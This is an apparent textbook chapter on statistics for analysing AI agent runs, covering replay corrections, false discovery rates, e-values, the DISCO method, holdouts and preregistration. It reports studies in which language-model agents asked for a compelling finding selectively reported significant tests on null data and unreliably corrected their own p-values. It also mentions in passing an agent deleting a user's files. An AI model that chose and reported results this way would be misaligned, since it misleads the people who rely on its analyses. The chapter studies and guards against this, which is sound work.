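### Agents that choose their own analysis

Language-model agents now make many of these choices. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested four of them on simulated trials of an employment programme. Each dataset covered 2,000 people and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. Each agent was prompted for one "compelling, defensible finding" and had to choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression itself.

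| Agent | Datasets with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The tests were sound, and the false findings came from the agents' choice of which test to report. When the team took analyses that GPT-6 Luna had chosen in a related simulation and ran them on new datasets without any effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant.

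The agents worked on economic and social data, not records of AI programs. But an agent exploring a table of runs has just as much freedom to choose outcomes, exclusions and comparisons, and asking it for the most interesting pattern puts it under similar pressure.

#### Correcting for the agent's choice

Nobody can rerun a human analyst with a blank memory, but an agent can start again from the same prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice depends on the results:

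1. Draw many random subsamples of the data.
2. Run the agent's finished analysis on each, and separate the subsamples where its p-value is at least as low as the original one from those where it is higher.
3. Give fresh copies of the agent subsamples from both groups, and count how often they choose the same analysis again.

If *a* is the share that choose it again in the favourable group and *b* is the share in the other group, then

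corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When *a* and *b* are equal, the p-value does not change.

In one application, GPT-6 Luna had to report a finding on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and chose attitudes to unemployment support because that had "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). The corrected p-value is therefore

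0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.03

The finding survived, although the evidence was weaker than it first looked.

On the simulated trials without effects, the correction reduced GPT-6 Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. It also makes real effects harder to detect. The team added a real effect on employment to new simulated trials and compared three approaches:

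| Increase in employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's chosen test, on new data | Agent's chosen test, corrected on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

The figures show how often each approach gave a significant result. Testing the agent's choice on new data worked better than correcting for it, but would require a second trial. The correction takes hundreds of agent runs for each finding and works only if the agent makes the same choice reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated trials without effects, no copy of the agent chose the original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a correction.

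Agents often try to correct their own p-values, but unreliably. On minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 analyses it had tried and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In repeat runs on subsamples, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended heavily on the path it happened to take. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053.

### The false discovery rate

A Bonferroni adjustment limits the chance of reporting even one false pattern, which is stricter than most exploration needs. An engineer investigating twenty patterns can usually tolerate two false ones, though not twelve.

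The false discovery proportion of a search is the number of false patterns it reports divided by the total number it reports, or zero if it reports no patterns. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the search. Suppose three searches report ten, five and no patterns, and the only false ones are two of the ten. The proportions are 20%, 0% and 0%, which average 6.7%. A 10% limit on the false discovery rate applies to the average, so a single search can exceed it, as the first one does here.

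Analysts usually control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α / K, where α is the permitted rate, and reports the k patterns with the smallest p-values. With 760 patterns and a permitted rate of 10%, the analyst can report 24 patterns if the 24th p-value is no higher than 0.0032. Under a Bonferroni adjustment at the same level, each reported pattern would need a p-value no higher than 0.00013.

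### E-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits an analyst who runs a known list of tests once. In an exploratory search, an analyst may test a hypothesis on a few runs, see a promising result and then collect more runs. Ordinary p-values do not account for this decision to continue based on earlier results. An engineer who recalculates a p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will get a false positive much more than 5% of the time.

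*E-values* are designed for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that an agent edits a file it has not opened in no more than 20% of runs. The gambler's balance triples after each run when this happens and halves after each run when it doesn't. At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. After ten runs, the balance is 3⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ $45.60 if the agent did this in six of them, and less than four cents if it did so in two.

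The evidence from successive bets is multiplied together. The engineer can check the balance after every run and decide whether to continue, because each new bet is fair whatever happened before. Each bet needs new runs, because the results of the first ten are already known.

### The e-BH rule

E-values have their own version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, called e-BH. The analyst decides in advance how many hypotheses to allow for, K, and sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. The analyst then finds the largest k for which

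k × (kth largest e-value) / K ≥ 1 / α

and reports the first k patterns. At a rate of 10%, the product of rank and e-value must be at least 10 × K. Suppose the four largest e-values are 200, 60, 50 and 5:

| Rank | E-value | Rank × e-value | Allowing for 10 hypotheses (at least 100) | Allowing for 20 hypotheses (at least 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | passes | fails |
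| 3 | 50 | 150 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | fails | fails |

The remaining e-values are below 5, so their products stay below 50 with ten hypotheses and below 100 with twenty, and none passes. The analyst therefore reports three patterns when allowing for ten hypotheses but only one when allowing for twenty. An analyst who allows for twenty but ends up testing only ten needlessly loses two discoveries.

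### DISCO

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) addresses this problem with DISCO, a method for discovering patterns in a model's behaviour. DISCO can query the model as it searches. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find prompts for which an image generator draws cats of a certain colour unusually often.

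#### Searches without a test

The team first tried five methods in which a language model searched for patterns without statistical tests. In the simplest, the target model answered questions about its own behaviour. In a more elaborate one, an investigator model sent queries, read the replies and kept a research log. Averaged over all the tasks, the five methods had false discovery rates between about 0.4 and 0.95.

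These searches relied on the searching model's judgement of what it had seen, and a model can mistake a few striking examples for a pattern. Four of the five methods reported an average of 7.5 patterns on every text task, though the number that held up when the team checked ranged from fewer than one to more than six. Users therefore couldn't tell from the length of the list how much the search had really found.

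Some combinations did much better. When a Claude model ran one of the adaptive searches on the recipe task, the false discovery rate was 0.08, compared with 0.83 when a Gemini model ran the same search on the same task. A user without a way to check the results couldn't have known which model's findings to trust.

#### Adding e-BH

The team then gave each method half of its queries for exploration and used the other half to test its proposals with e-BH. This lowered the false discovery rates to roughly the intended 10% on average, although some combinations on the image tasks stayed well above it. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, because the search had fewer queries to explore with and there was too little evidence for some real patterns to pass the test.

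#### What the search may not see

DISCO tests hypotheses during the search. In each round, it picks a new hypothesis or one already under test and sends a batch of new queries to the target model. It converts each batch's p-value into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by it. In the experiments, it stopped testing a hypothesis after three batches or once the running e-value reached 50.

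At the end, DISCO applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses it actually tested, so it doesn't have to guess that number in advance. But if the search has access to the e-values, it could get a false hypothesis accepted by no longer proposing new ones. For example, a false hypothesis that has reached an e-value of 100 by luck passes at a 10% rate if the search stops after testing ten hypotheses, but not if it tests an eleventh.

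DISCO therefore restricts the information available to the part that chooses hypotheses. That part gets the text of earlier hypotheses, how many batches each has received, and a rough category for the strength of the evidence, but not exact e-values or any of the target model's replies. Madras and colleagues prove that, under these restrictions and a few other assumptions, the false discovery rate stays within a limit the user can calculate.

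The search therefore cannot read the replies and notice something unexpected, which is how a lot of exploration works. The team also tested a version that could see everything but had to meet a stricter final rule. On the text tasks, it made fewer true discoveries than the restricted version (5.3 against 8.9), so the extra access did not make up for the stricter rule in these tests.

#### Results

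These are averages for the text tasks, with the two versions of DISCO combined:

| Method | Patterns reported | Patterns that held up | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target model | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Investigator model | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Investigator model with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Batch-by-batch search with a fixed number of hypotheses | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.01 |
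| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.00 |

A pattern held up if it was significant in 100 new queries. (The last column uses a different estimate, so it doesn't exactly match the two before it.)

DISCO made more true discoveries than the investigator model did without any tests, so controlling errors doesn't have to reduce the number of true discoveries. But this advantage depends on the task. When the team looked for conditions in which an image generator draws accurate reflections, DISCO found about one true pattern per search, while the investigator without tests found more than two.

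A simpler rule did almost as well as DISCO overall. It accepted any hypothesis with an e-value above 10, regardless of how many the search had tested. On the text tasks it found slightly more true patterns than DISCO, with a similarly low false discovery rate. But it exceeded the intended false discovery rate in a simulation where real patterns were rare. The rule probably works only when a language model's guesses are often right, and an engineer searching for something unfamiliar has little reason to assume they will be.

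DISCO needs a target that stays the same during the search and can answer new queries on demand. These conditions are easy to meet for recipes, but the search would be slow and expensive if the target were an agent that works for an hour on each task. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts the search used to test it.

### Comparing the remedies

The best remedy depends on how many runs there are and how many patterns the analyst has tried. Suppose an engineer has 250 runs, half of which contain some property, and that this property really does raise the failure rate from 30% to 50%. This table gives the approximate chance of confirming it:

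| Approach | Threshold | Chance of confirming |
|---|---|---|
| Name the pattern in advance, test on all 250 runs | 0.05 | 91% |
| Test 20 patterns on all 250 runs, with a Bonferroni adjustment | 0.0025 | 61% |
| Test 760 patterns on all 250 runs, with a Bonferroni adjustment | 0.00007 | 24% |
| Explore 125 runs, test one pattern on the other 125 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Explore all 250 runs, test one pattern on 250 fresh runs | 0.05 | 91% |

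The last two figures assume that the exploration has already picked out the pattern, which is less likely with 125 runs than with 250.

Holding out half the runs works about as well here as adjusting for 20 tests, and much better than adjusting for 760. Adjustment therefore suits a short list of patterns that the analyst can write down. When the search is long, or nobody can count the choices, holding out runs is the better method because it works however the analyst found the pattern.

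#### When runs are cheap

Fresh runs are the best choice if the engineer has the resources to collect them. The engineer can explore all the existing runs, choose a few patterns, and collect new data for those alone. The new runs can include tasks that were not in the original set. The engineer can also create the suspected cause deliberately, for example by making the search tool time out in a random half of the new runs. This tests whether timeouts cause failures, which held-out runs cannot do.

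Fresh runs can properly test a pattern only if the engineer decides beforehand how to analyse them. *Preregistration* means recording that plan before seeing the data. For the timeouts, the plan should state which tasks and model to use, what counts as a timeout and as a failure, which runs to exclude, how many runs to collect and which test to apply. Without a plan, the engineer could adjust these choices after seeing the new data, just as with the old.

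An analyst who writes a plan still has to correct for the number of tests. If the plan lists fifty patterns, two or three will probably pass by chance. A plan also does not help if the analyst has already explored the data, because the earlier results will influence what goes into it.

#### When only an archive exists

Sometimes nobody can collect more runs, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or because the runs involved study participants. In that case, the analyst should set aside part of the archive before anyone reads it.

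Holding out whole tasks is usually better than holding out individual runs. Suppose one task contains a misleading file name that causes most of its twenty runs to fail. If the analyst splits the runs at random, about ten will be in each half, and the pattern will reappear in the held-out half even though it comes from only one task.

Held-out runs also lose their value with use. If a pattern fails on them, and the analyst adjusts its definition and retests it on the same runs, those runs have become part of the exploration.

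A person who has read the whole archive can no longer hold out part of it for testing. A language-model agent can start again without its memory, so an engineer can give a fresh copy half of the tasks and test its proposals on the other half. The engineer must not pass on anything the first search found, and should not rewrite the prompt in light of it. Otherwise, the options are a randomization test, a correction for every pattern the search could have reported, and, if an agent did the search, the replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues. The simplest fallback is to present the pattern as a hypothesis for somebody else to test.

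In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) carefully analysed 17,930 archived messages from conversations between a GPT-4o agent and young adults who were thinking about their careers. An earlier randomized trial had found that people who talked to the agent ended up with slightly more doubts about their careers than people who answered similar questions in writing. The team wanted to know which of the agent's behaviours might explain this.

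The team decided in advance to apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each group of tests. The first 48 tests checked whether the agent's behaviour on a given day predicted how a person felt that evening, and found no reliable link. Another 32 tests compared people's conversations over the whole programme with their answers at the end. One association remained after correction. People whom the agent asked more often to make a decision had more career doubt afterwards, even after adjusting for their earlier doubt.

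This association is unlikely to be a chance result of running 32 tests (adjusted p < 0.001), but the evidence from outside those tests is weaker. In a smaller group of 51 students, the association was less than half as strong and not significant (p = 0.40), though the group was too small to rule out an effect as large as in the main group. Before opening a further set of survey answers, the team also wrote down two predictions, that people who received more demands would list more career options and that they would feel more torn by other people's advice. Neither result was significant.

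Correction also cannot show what caused the doubt. The agent repeated its question when people hesitated, so hesitant people received more demands, but they may have become more doubtful even without them. Nepal and colleagues therefore describe pressure to decide as the best-supported explanation, not a proven cause. A new trial could settle the question by limiting how many demands the agent makes of a random half of the participants.

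### Claims that need no test

All these remedies are for patterns, which are claims about what tends to happen. A claim that something happened at least once, or that it can happen, needs only one good example. Madras and colleagues similarly distinguish a failure mode, which is a pattern, from a failure case, which is a single instance.

Some findings need only one example. If a transcript shows an agent calling a tool that isn't installed, the engineer doesn't need a p-value to conclude that the tool is missing, but should still check the environment directly, because an error such as "command not found" could also come from a misspelled name. One solution that CAISI accidentally left in a Cybench configuration file was enough to prove that the task was faulty, and a single run in which an agent deletes a user's files disproves the claim that it never does so.

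An analyst also doesn't need a significance test to describe the runs in an archive. Nepal and colleagues found that the agent questioned a participant's plans in 1.2% of its messages in the main study, where it was instructed to do so gently. That figure depends on accurate labels, but it covers every message in that study, so it has no sampling error. Chance matters when someone uses the figure to predict what the agent would do with other people.

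An engineer can act on a pattern before confirming it if the action is quick and safe. Installing a missing tool takes a few minutes and is worth doing even if its absence affects only one run in a thousand. But claiming that the missing tool explains a model's low score requires running the same tasks with and without the tool.
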